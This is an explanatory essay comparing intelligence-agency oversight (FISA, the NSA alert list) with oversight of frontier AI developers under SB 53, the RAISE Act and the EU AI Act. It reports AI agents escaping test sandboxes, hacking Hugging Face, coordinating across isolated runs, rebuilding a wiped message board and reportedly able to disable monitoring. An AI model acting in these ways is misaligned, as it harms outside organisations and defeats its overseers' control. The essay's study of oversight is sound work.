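# How overseeing frontier AI developers differs from overseeing intelligence agencies

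## How intelligence agencies and AI developers are overseen

People outside the chain of command oversee intelligence agencies. In the United States and Britain, they include judges, legislators, inspectors and commissioners. Most work in secret, because an agency's targets could evade it if they knew its methods. The American system took its present form in the late 1970s, after a Senate investigation showed that the agencies had spent decades spying on people at home, including civil rights campaigners and war protesters.

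Oversight of frontier AI developers is much newer than oversight of intelligence agencies. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first American state law written for them took effect only in January 2026. People who design these rules look to the intelligence record for lessons, usually of the form "oversight of surveillance failed because of X, so build oversight with Y". But X may be missing at an AI company, in which case Y solves nothing. No published study seems to make the full comparison, so judgements without a named author are inferences from the laws and records.

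### Intelligence oversight since the Church Committee

The Senate set up the Church Committee in January 1975, a month after the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had run a large illegal operation against the antiwar movement. Senator Frank Church of Idaho chaired it. The committee had subpoena power and months of access to agency files, and it held some hearings in public. It documented COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programme to disrupt political groups, which included a campaign to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. It also found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and that telegraph companies had given copies of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors for about thirty years. The committee published its final reports in six books in 1976 and then dissolved.

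Congress then created permanent oversight bodies. The Senate set up an intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created the FISA court. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) traces the Act to the hearings of those years and to a Supreme Court ruling that domestic security surveillance needs a judge's approval. Before the government wiretaps someone inside the country for foreign intelligence, a FISA court judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is likely to use the line or account to be tapped.

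Since 2008 much of the court's work has been under Section 702, which allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress added the section that year and let it lapse in June 2026. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the judges approved yearly certifications and general procedures but had no say over who the targets were. The number of targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024. Goitein works at the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law, and her figures come mostly from government reports.

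The main overseers differ a good deal in what they can see and what they can order:

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| FISA court (US) | Applications, procedures and compliance reports that the government files | Approval, refusal or modification of surveillance; fixes for violations that come to its notice |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Classified briefings and documents; agencies have a legal duty to keep them informed | Testimony and papers, by subpoena; anything further takes a law or a budget that Congress as a whole must pass |
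| Inspectors general (US) | Nearly all the records and staff of their own agency | No changes; they recommend, and report to the agency's head and to Congress |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Classified records of counterterrorism programmes | No changes; it advises and publishes |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Warrant applications, and the agencies' records and systems on inspection | Refusal of a warrant that a minister has already signed |
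| Investigatory Powers Tribunal (UK) | Evidence that the agencies must give it, often in closed session | Cancellation of warrants, destruction of records, compensation |

Among the American bodies in the table, those with the widest access to files have the least power to act on what they find. They can also be fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. The Board has still been an important source of public facts. Goitein cites its 2023 report for the finding that the NSA was taking in about 85 million internet transactions a year from the cables that carry traffic into and out of the country.

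Individuals can complain more easily in Britain, where anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can go to the Tribunal without first proving that it happened. In 2015 the Tribunal ruled that it had been unlawful for GCHQ, the British signals agency, to receive intercepted material from the NSA before December 2014, because the public knew too little about the rules for such sharing.

Throughout the period, secrecy weakened oversight by leaving overseers to rely on the agency's own account of what it was doing. By Donohue's count, the FISA court issued more than 14,000 orders but only one public opinion from 1978 to 2001. It ruled on sealed applications with only the government present. Later its judges had to police an executive branch that broke their orders, left out critical facts and at times misled them, as it did about phone records in an episode that came to light in 2009. Goitein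 recounts that the government also refused to give legislators even a rough estimate of how many Americans' communications it collected under Section 702. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large store of classified documents, and the public learned what overseers had accepted in closed review.

The first document to appear in print was a FISA court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over daily records of which numbers its customers called, when and for how long. The court had approved such orders since 2006 after hearing only the government's side, and the intelligence committees knew about them. Other documents described PRISM, under which American internet companies gave the government the communications of Section 702 targets. Once the phone records programme was public, opponents could challenge it in open court. Less than two years later,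 in 2015, a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the programme in that form. The disclosures also led to many more court opinions becoming public. Donohue counts six public opinions of the FISA court and its appeals court up to 2012, and eighty-eight by early 2021.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed both secret programmes in 2014. It found no sound legal basis for the phone-records programme but judged the core of Section 702 to be within the statute. Closed review can be useful. Goitein, a critic of Section 702, grants that court opinions and a report by the Justice Department's inspector general point to fewer FBI violations since Congress changed the rules in 2024. But she adds that the FBI neither tracked nor audited searches its agents made by one particular method, so nobody, including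 overseers who rely on the FBI's logs, knows how many of those searches broke the rules.

### Who oversees AI developers in December 2026

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted in December that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The binding rules for frontier developers come from a few states and the European Union.

California's SB 53 is the American law that has been applied the most. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework, which states the catastrophic risks it tests for and what it will do about them. It must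 also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models used inside the company. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company in this group.

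Ziosi and colleagues (2026) summarize the law's approach in the title of their Carnegie Endowment report on putting it into practice, *Trust but Verify*. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the claims. The statute's provisions for trusting companies are much more developed than its provisions for checking them. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but no provision lets it enter a developer's premises, run its own test on a model or hold up a release. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

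An incident in July 2026 illustrates that last worry. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law's definitions suggest why, since a break-in at another company that injures nobody can fall outside all of them. An incident is reportable if it causes death or injury in certain ways, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is one in which a model deceives its own developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

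On paper, the European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws and gives its overseer more power than any of them. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

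New York's law has been enacted but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares most of its wording with California's law, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident rather than California's 15 days, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme at the developers' expense and can write further reporting rules. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, though the statement mostly records the company's owners and contacts.

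Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publication of the results. The Coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's language, and its summary gives no starting date, so the Act itself is a safer source for anyone relying on the audit requirement.

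Everything else on the list is voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, both test frontier models under agreements with the developers. Neither has statutory power to demand a model or block its release. The White House accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), NDTV Profit's report of the signing, makes clear that it is not legally enforceable.

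Duties and promises overlap more than this sorting implies. A safety framework starts as a promise, since the developer writes it, but the California and New York laws expose a large developer to a penalty for breaking it. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it decides most of what the framework commits it to.

Congress may also restrict state law. So far, attempts to override it have been limited to an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). As introduced in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is more or less everything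 the three state laws do. But the Democrats won both houses in November, and one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The case for the comparison

The two systems have some similarities, including in the wording of the statutes. California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on the internal use of models to staff with a "specific need to know", a phrase from the handling of classified papers. Both California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The public will get an anonymized annual summary, beginning in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. This secrecy is reasonable, because a report on how a model got past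 its controls could help someone repeat it. Intelligence agencies justify their own secrecy in a similar way, often with good reason.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect US national security, as well as trade secrets or its own cybersecurity. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and California and New York both require it to keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither state's law counts lawful federal government activity as a source of catastrophic risk, and California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

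Overseers in both fields also have few organisations to oversee. A handful of agencies do most of the secret surveillance, and thresholds of computing power and revenue confine the heaviest duties to a handful of AI companies. Overseers therefore deal with the same people year after year, and few outsiders understand the work. Goitein complains that in 2024 Congress tilted the choice of independent advisers to the FISA court towards former government personnel. On the AI side, one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves suggest that a state looking for expert help will often find it in people with past or future ties to the companies, though they are not evidence that the report was biased.

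Technical complexity makes the small pool matter more. Donohue describes FISA judges trying to apply language from 1978 to technologies its drafters had never seen. Legislators writing AI law face a similar problem, which Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review each year whether the definition of a frontier model still fits.

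The closest similarity is that both kinds of overseer know less than the organisations they oversee. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and related conduct (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint alleges that the true extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this, saying it has published detailed technical and independent reports and shared information with the Attorney General. Both sides may be partly right. Part of the state's case, such as the claim that agents inside OpenAI could switch off monitoring, comes from OpenAI's own publications, so the Attorney General is to some extent relying on the company's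 account of itself, as the FISA judges relied on the NSA's. But an intelligence agency's files are secret because revealing them is a crime, whereas most of what an AI company withholds is secret because the company owns it and has decided not to show it.

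## How to test whether a lesson carries over

A lesson from surveillance is an argument from analogy. Oversight of the intelligence agencies failed in a certain way, AI developers resemble the agencies, so oversight of AI developers will fail the same way unless someone designs it differently. Some arguments of this form are good, but many are worthless. Philosophers have never found a general rule for telling the good ones from the bad, though Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha have narrowed down what to look for.

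### Why counting similarities does not work

An added similarity can weaken an analogy, although textbooks usually say that more similarities make it stronger. Bartha gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold works against life, so the argument is weaker for Mars today than for Mars back then.

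Hesse argued in 1966 that an analogy in science is sound only if whatever someone transfers from one case to the other is causally connected to the features the cases share. The analogy also fails if the second case lacks an essential property or causal relation of the first. Bartha thinks both conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways. His argument was reasonable even though he knew of no cause linking those similarities to the attraction. Bartha also objects that nobody can tell which properties are essential without knowing what the analogy is meant to prove. His own method is to spell out the connection in the original case and then look for a "critical disanalogy", something the connection depends on that is missing from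 the new case.

Hesse's insistence on causes is worth keeping for oversight. Franklin could propose an experiment to settle the matter, but a legislature that copies a remedy because two organisations look alike may not find out for years that it chose the wrong one.

### The five steps

Applied to oversight, this way of thinking gives a test with five steps:

1. State the surveillance failure, as a particular event and not as a general complaint.
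2. Name its cause.
3. List the conditions that the cause needs.
4. Check whether each condition holds among AI developers.
5. Give a verdict: the lesson carries over, carries over with changes, or does not carry over.

A lesson carries over if all the conditions are present. It carries over with changes if the cause is present but the original remedy relied on something that overseers of AI developers lack. It does not carry over if a condition that the cause needs is missing, although there may be some other reason to adopt the rule it recommends. As Bartha says, analogies can show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously. They do not establish that a remedy will work at an AI company, even if the lesson carries over unchanged.

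Naming the cause is the hardest step, because experts disagree about why oversight failed. *Searching for Accountability Under FISA* (Margulies, 2021) blames regulatory capture. In Margulies's account, the FBI used its better information and personal connections to win over the Justice Department, which should have been restraining it. His examples start in the Second World War and include the wiretap on Martin Luther King in the 1960s and a flawed request during the 2016 election to monitor Carter Page, a former aide to the Trump campaign. If he is right, the FISA court needs the public advocate he proposes, and senior officials need to review each application afresh. Someone who thinks the judges mainly lacked a way to check technical facts would start with a different reform. Margulies sees some of that problem too, since he would also give the court a special master for technology. Each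 diagnosis still leads to a different lesson, which has to be tested separately.

### A worked case: the NSA's alert list

The phone-records episode of 2009 is a good example because the government has declassified both the court's order and much of its own explanation. The FISA court let the NSA search the bulk phone records only with numbers for which facts gave rise to a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist organisation.

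The NSA also kept an alert list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and compared the whole list with incoming records every day. In January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%, met the standard, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009). Yet in its first report to the court, in August 2006, the NSA had claimed that every foreign number on the list, which then held 3,980 numbers, had met the standard. It repeated much the same description in every report up to December 2008. The discrepancy emerged only after Justice Department lawyers discussed the list with NSA staff at a briefing on 9 January 2009, according to the US government's *Memorandum of US* (2009). The court received notice of the problem within a week.

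That sequence fits Margulies's diagnosis poorly, since a visit by the Justice Department's lawyers led to the disclosure. The NSA gave a more mundane explanation. A lawyer at the agency drafted the 2006 description and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true. People who knew the programme did not correct it. The operational staff and the lawyers who reviewed the draft meant different things by the same terms, and no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

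The NSA also suggested that some of its staff had thought the restriction covered only "archived" data. Judge Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", in a ruling that Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV* describes as caustic in places. He did not settle how much of the rest was honest confusion. Either way, the court could not have noticed the error, because it knew only what the agency had told it about the system.

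The alert list was one of several problems that came to light. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software, but two analysts then made the same mistake with another 280 numbers. In February 2009, while reviewing its own systems, the agency found a second automated tool that had been running unapproved searches since May 2006. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was following the rules.

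So the cause was a false description of a system that nobody fully understood, given to a court that had no other source. It needed four conditions:

- the overseer relies on the organisation's own account;
- nobody in the organisation understands the whole system;
- the people who write the account are not the people who run the system;
- nobody regularly compares the account with the system.

Secrecy is not on the list because it did not cause the error. If the NSA had published its reports, readers would have seen the same false description that the judges saw. Secrecy probably helped the error last, though, since publication might have prompted an analyst who knew better to speak up.

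California clearly relies on developers' own accounts, because its Office of Emergency Services has no power to inspect. The European Union relies on them less, at least on paper, because the Commission can test models itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that people will find it "less and less tolerable" to depend on what AI companies choose to disclose.

There is also good evidence that developers do not fully understand their own systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, reports that engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Between May and July, agents had been communicating across test runs that should have been separate. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted its evaluations, the agents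 built a new one within days. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Both companies learned what their models had been doing by checking afterwards, as the NSA did. None of this shows that either company gave a regulator a false description.

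There is less evidence about who writes the reports, because developers have published little about how they draft them. But lawyers, who did not build the system, will normally review a report that can lead to legal penalties. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, which may come close to regular comparison.

On this evidence, the lesson carries over, at least in the American states without an audit rule. The FISA court had only the agency's description of a system that nobody fully understood, so someone who did not write a developer's reports should compare them with the system itself.

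Walton's remedy would need changes before California could copy it. He let the NSA keep collecting records but barred it from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved the search or there was an imminent threat to life. The ban was to last until the agency had restored the court's confidence, and he also wanted a sworn statement that its technical fixes had been tested and worked. He could insist on this because the programme needed the court's permission to continue. California's office gives no permission that it could withhold, so legislators would have to create one. The NSA's problems also continued after the remedy. In November 2009, Donohue notes, the court was dealing with search results that the NSA had sent to 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training.

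There is also less to check at an AI company. Whether a phone number has passed a review is a yes-or-no fact, but *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on what AI regulators could learn from banking and nuclear power, points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. An inspector could much more easily find out whether monitoring was switched on, or which agents could reach the internet, than whether the developer's conclusion about safety was right.

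### Two ways the test goes wrong

The NSA is a government agency that spies on people and OpenAI is a company that sells software, but that big difference had little to do with how the false description of the alert list arose, so it is a poor reason to dismiss the example. The difference comes closest to mattering in the court's reasons for trusting the NSA. Walton wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government, partly because national security is the executive's responsibility and partly because the programme was so large. A developer cannot expect deference on the first ground, but California's office relies on developers anyway, so the condition of reliance still holds.

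The opposite mistake is to accept a lesson just because both kinds of organisation are secretive. Congress has required officials to review significant FISA court opinions for release, and Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, credits the published opinions with showing the public how some surveillance programmes worked. Such a review lets officials lift the classification that keeps a document secret, but most of an AI developer's documents are not classified. A legislature that wants those documents published can require it, as California did with safety frameworks. The difference between a company and a government agency hardly mattered for the alert list, but here it means that the lesson does not carry over to those documents.

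### How Deeks and Wills use the precedent

Ashley Deeks, a law professor, connects intelligence oversight with AI, but she writes about overseeing the government rather than AI developers. Her phrase "double black box" refers to security agencies that use AI. Classification hides their decisions from outsiders, and the software's opacity hides its reasoning even from the officials who rely on it. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay previewing her 2025 book, she argues that the usual overseers, such as Congress, the courts and inspectors general, will need outside help. She suggests foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies, because the government needs their information or infrastructure, which they may be able to use as leverage.

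In this argument, she therefore treats AI developers mainly as a possible check on the government and does not claim that the NSA's record shows how to oversee them. Patel doubts that developers would be much of a check, since they are pushing for more use of AI in national security and warning against regulation. She also quotes Deeks's concession that companies could be "careless or untruthful" about their training data.

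Another of Patel's objections shows how to check a condition. Deeks wants Congress to adapt the rules under which agencies report covert actions. Patel replies that those rules depend on there being separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may be running all the time, so Congress would have to decide what counts as reportable. The same difficulty seems to apply to developers, since California's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

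Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, writes directly about the companies and takes his model from banking. He defines supervision as oversight by officials who can gather non-public information and have discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and require changes. Wills would forbid companies to train models above a threshold of computing power unless they accept similar supervision, and the supervisors could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. He points to aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety as other fields where regulators face complex technology and know less than the companies. He does not use intelligence agencies as a precedent. In the abstract of his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervision is justified only where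 no other kind of regulation would work, and he thinks this is true of frontier AI. He also admits that supervisors can become too deferential, especially when the companies pay much better than the government.

Lessons from banking also need testing, and *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* partly tests them. It lists the conditions that seem to justify close supervision of banks and nuclear plants, such as complexity, speed and a small number of firms, and checks whether each applies to AI. It leaves open whether AI companies are especially prone to gaming fixed reporting rules, and warns that a system of supervision may exist for political reasons and not because it works. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, and even teams of that size depend on the bank to select and organise what they read.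 The FISA court has a more severe form of this problem. A supervisor with the power to interview staff could have asked the people who ran the alert list in 2006 whether the lawyer's description was right.

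## What courts can force a developer to reveal and change

A lawyer taking sworn testimony could also have asked the NSA's staff how the alert list worked. American lawsuits allow this during discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. People who sue intelligence agencies seldom obtain much through discovery, because the government is immune from some claims and can withhold the evidence for many others. AI companies normally have neither protection. California's November 2026 case against OpenAI is starting to show how much the difference matters.

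### Why suits against the agencies fail

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government unless Congress consents by statute. Congress has allowed many claims for negligence by federal employees since 1946, and most suits that seek a court order to stop unlawful conduct, rather than money, since 1976. Victims of surveillance can still have claims that neither exception covers. In 2010 a federal judge awarded damages to two lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, over wiretapping without a warrant. An appeals court reversed the award in 2012 because, although FISA lets people sue over illegal wiretaps, Congress had never clearly agreed that they could sue the government itself.

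Evidence is usually a bigger problem than immunity. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report.

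Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies however much the plaintiff needs the evidence. The Air Force later declassified the accident report, and the daughter of one of the dead men came across it in 2000, decades after the widows had settled. The report described an engine fire and heat shields that the Air Force had failed to fit, and it gave no technical details of the secret equipment.

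In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) did not replace the state secrets privilege. Three Muslim men in southern California had sued the FBI for sending a paid informant into their mosques. They argued that FISA had replaced the privilege with a procedure in which a judge examines wiretap material in private if the attorney general swears that disclosure would harm national security. The Court did not decide whether the privilege should end their case.

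The state secrets privilege ended *Wikimedia v. NSA*, which the foundation that runs Wikipedia brought in 2015 over the NSA's collection of traffic from internet cables. In 2021 an appeals court accepted that Wikimedia had enough public evidence to put in dispute whether the NSA had copied its communications. The court dismissed the suit anyway, because the government could not have defended itself without revealing how the programme worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023. No judge in the case had ruled on whether the surveillance was lawful.

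These cases do not show that ordinary courts are unable to oversee an AI developer's secret work, or that a legislature should give the job to a special body with access to the secrets, as Britain did for its intelligence agencies with the Tribunal. That conclusion would require either that the law shield the defendant from suit or that the defendant's claim of secrecy defeat the plaintiff's need for evidence, however great the need. Neither condition normally holds for an AI developer.

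The government can still shield private companies from lawsuits, however. In 2008 Congress gave immunity to telephone companies that had helped the NSA wiretap without warrants, which ended dozens of lawsuits. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a private company accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to secret interrogations, after the government claimed the state secrets privilege. A suit against an AI developer that does classified work could be dismissed the same way. Nobody has suggested that the privilege covers the tests at issue in California.

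### California's case against OpenAI

*People v. OpenAI* arose from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reports that the agents ran on two models, one of them unreleased, and took evaluation answers from a Hugging Face database. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the intrusion.

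Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September. He served an investigative subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta's first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The second claim is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the safety or rights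 of a whole community. Bonta argues that the damage unsafe tests could cause to companies, public bodies and anyone online outweighs their benefit to society. Both claims rest on general laws that are older than the AI industry, which helped him because SB 53 had not covered the attack.

In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

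These are allegations, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* shortly after the filing. But one of the most important facts in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which may make the figure sound worse than it is, because an agent can escape its controls in a test without harming anyone outside. IBTimes UK pointed out that the cases were self-reported and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

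Even so, a state official obtained a figure from OpenAI within three months of announcing his investigation. The government refused to give legislators a comparable estimate for Section 702. In August, 29 House members had sent OpenAI 23 questions about the attack, including how often in the past year a model deployed inside the company had taken unauthorised action. The members were in the minority party and could not issue a subpoena, so OpenAI did not have to answer.

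The two sides disagree about the rest of OpenAI's response to Bonta. He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. He also says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the company has worked constructively with the office and will continue to share information. OpenAI has counted more than 80 incidents, so it presumably has a list of them, which it could have sent in the month and a half it had. Searching and reviewing all the relevant records of a large company could reasonably take longer, and lawyers often argue over the scope of a subpoena for longer than that.

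California law lets the attorney general ask a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena. By suing, Bonta also gets discovery, so a judge can now order OpenAI to produce its logs and make its engineers and executives testify. If OpenAI disobeys, the judge can fine it or, in serious cases, treat disputed facts as proven against it. Wikimedia had none of these options once the government had claimed the state secrets privilege.

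If the state wins, the court could change how OpenAI works. Bonta wants it to order monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also asking for civil penalties and for the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The two safeguards are a sensible choice because a court could check compliance with them much more easily than with an order to make the models "safe".

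CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's main public reply is that California has singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. This reply has some support, since Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed by early August that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. All three companies used the same testing contractor, Irregular, whose environments stayed connected to the internet with the models' safeguards deliberately off. But Irregular attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to a misconfigured environment and says they were not escapes. Even if every lab has the same problem, OpenAI would still need to explain what it told the public about its own controls.

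The reply is stronger as a criticism of using lawsuits for oversight. An order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could keep testing as before. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, tried to avoid this problem in November by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division together in the same San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That order would be far more drastic than the one California is seeking, and it will be harder to get.

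### What other cases have brought into the open

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing developer, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case led to the most revealing discovery so far, which made public years of emails among the founders and produced sworn testimony in October 2025 from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a consistent pattern of lying. The directors fired Altman that November, and he returned within days. OpenAI then hired a law firm to review the episode but published only a short summary of its findings. The public learned much more from Sutskever's deposition, almost two years after the firing.

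Most of this concerned how OpenAI's leaders treated one another and what they had promised about profit. Little of it covered what the models could do, because Musk's lawyers asked for what would help Musk. A public overseer has to ask its own questions rather than count on a private plaintiff to ask them.

Discovery can reach technical records too. The *New York Times* and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission, and asked for a large sample of users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. In August, House members complained that OpenAI had not released the logs of the July attack. California will presumably want those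 logs, and OpenAI will find it harder to object on privacy grounds because they come from agents talking mostly to each other.

Developers can also use discovery against their critics. While defending itself against Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group that had helped draft SB 53, and another critic, The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said that OpenAI wanted his communications about the bill with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was looking for undisclosed ties to Musk or other competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Both groups deny that Musk funds them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Answering such a request can take a small group a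 lot of time and money, and an overseer that relies on outside critics for information should expect some of them to become more careful.

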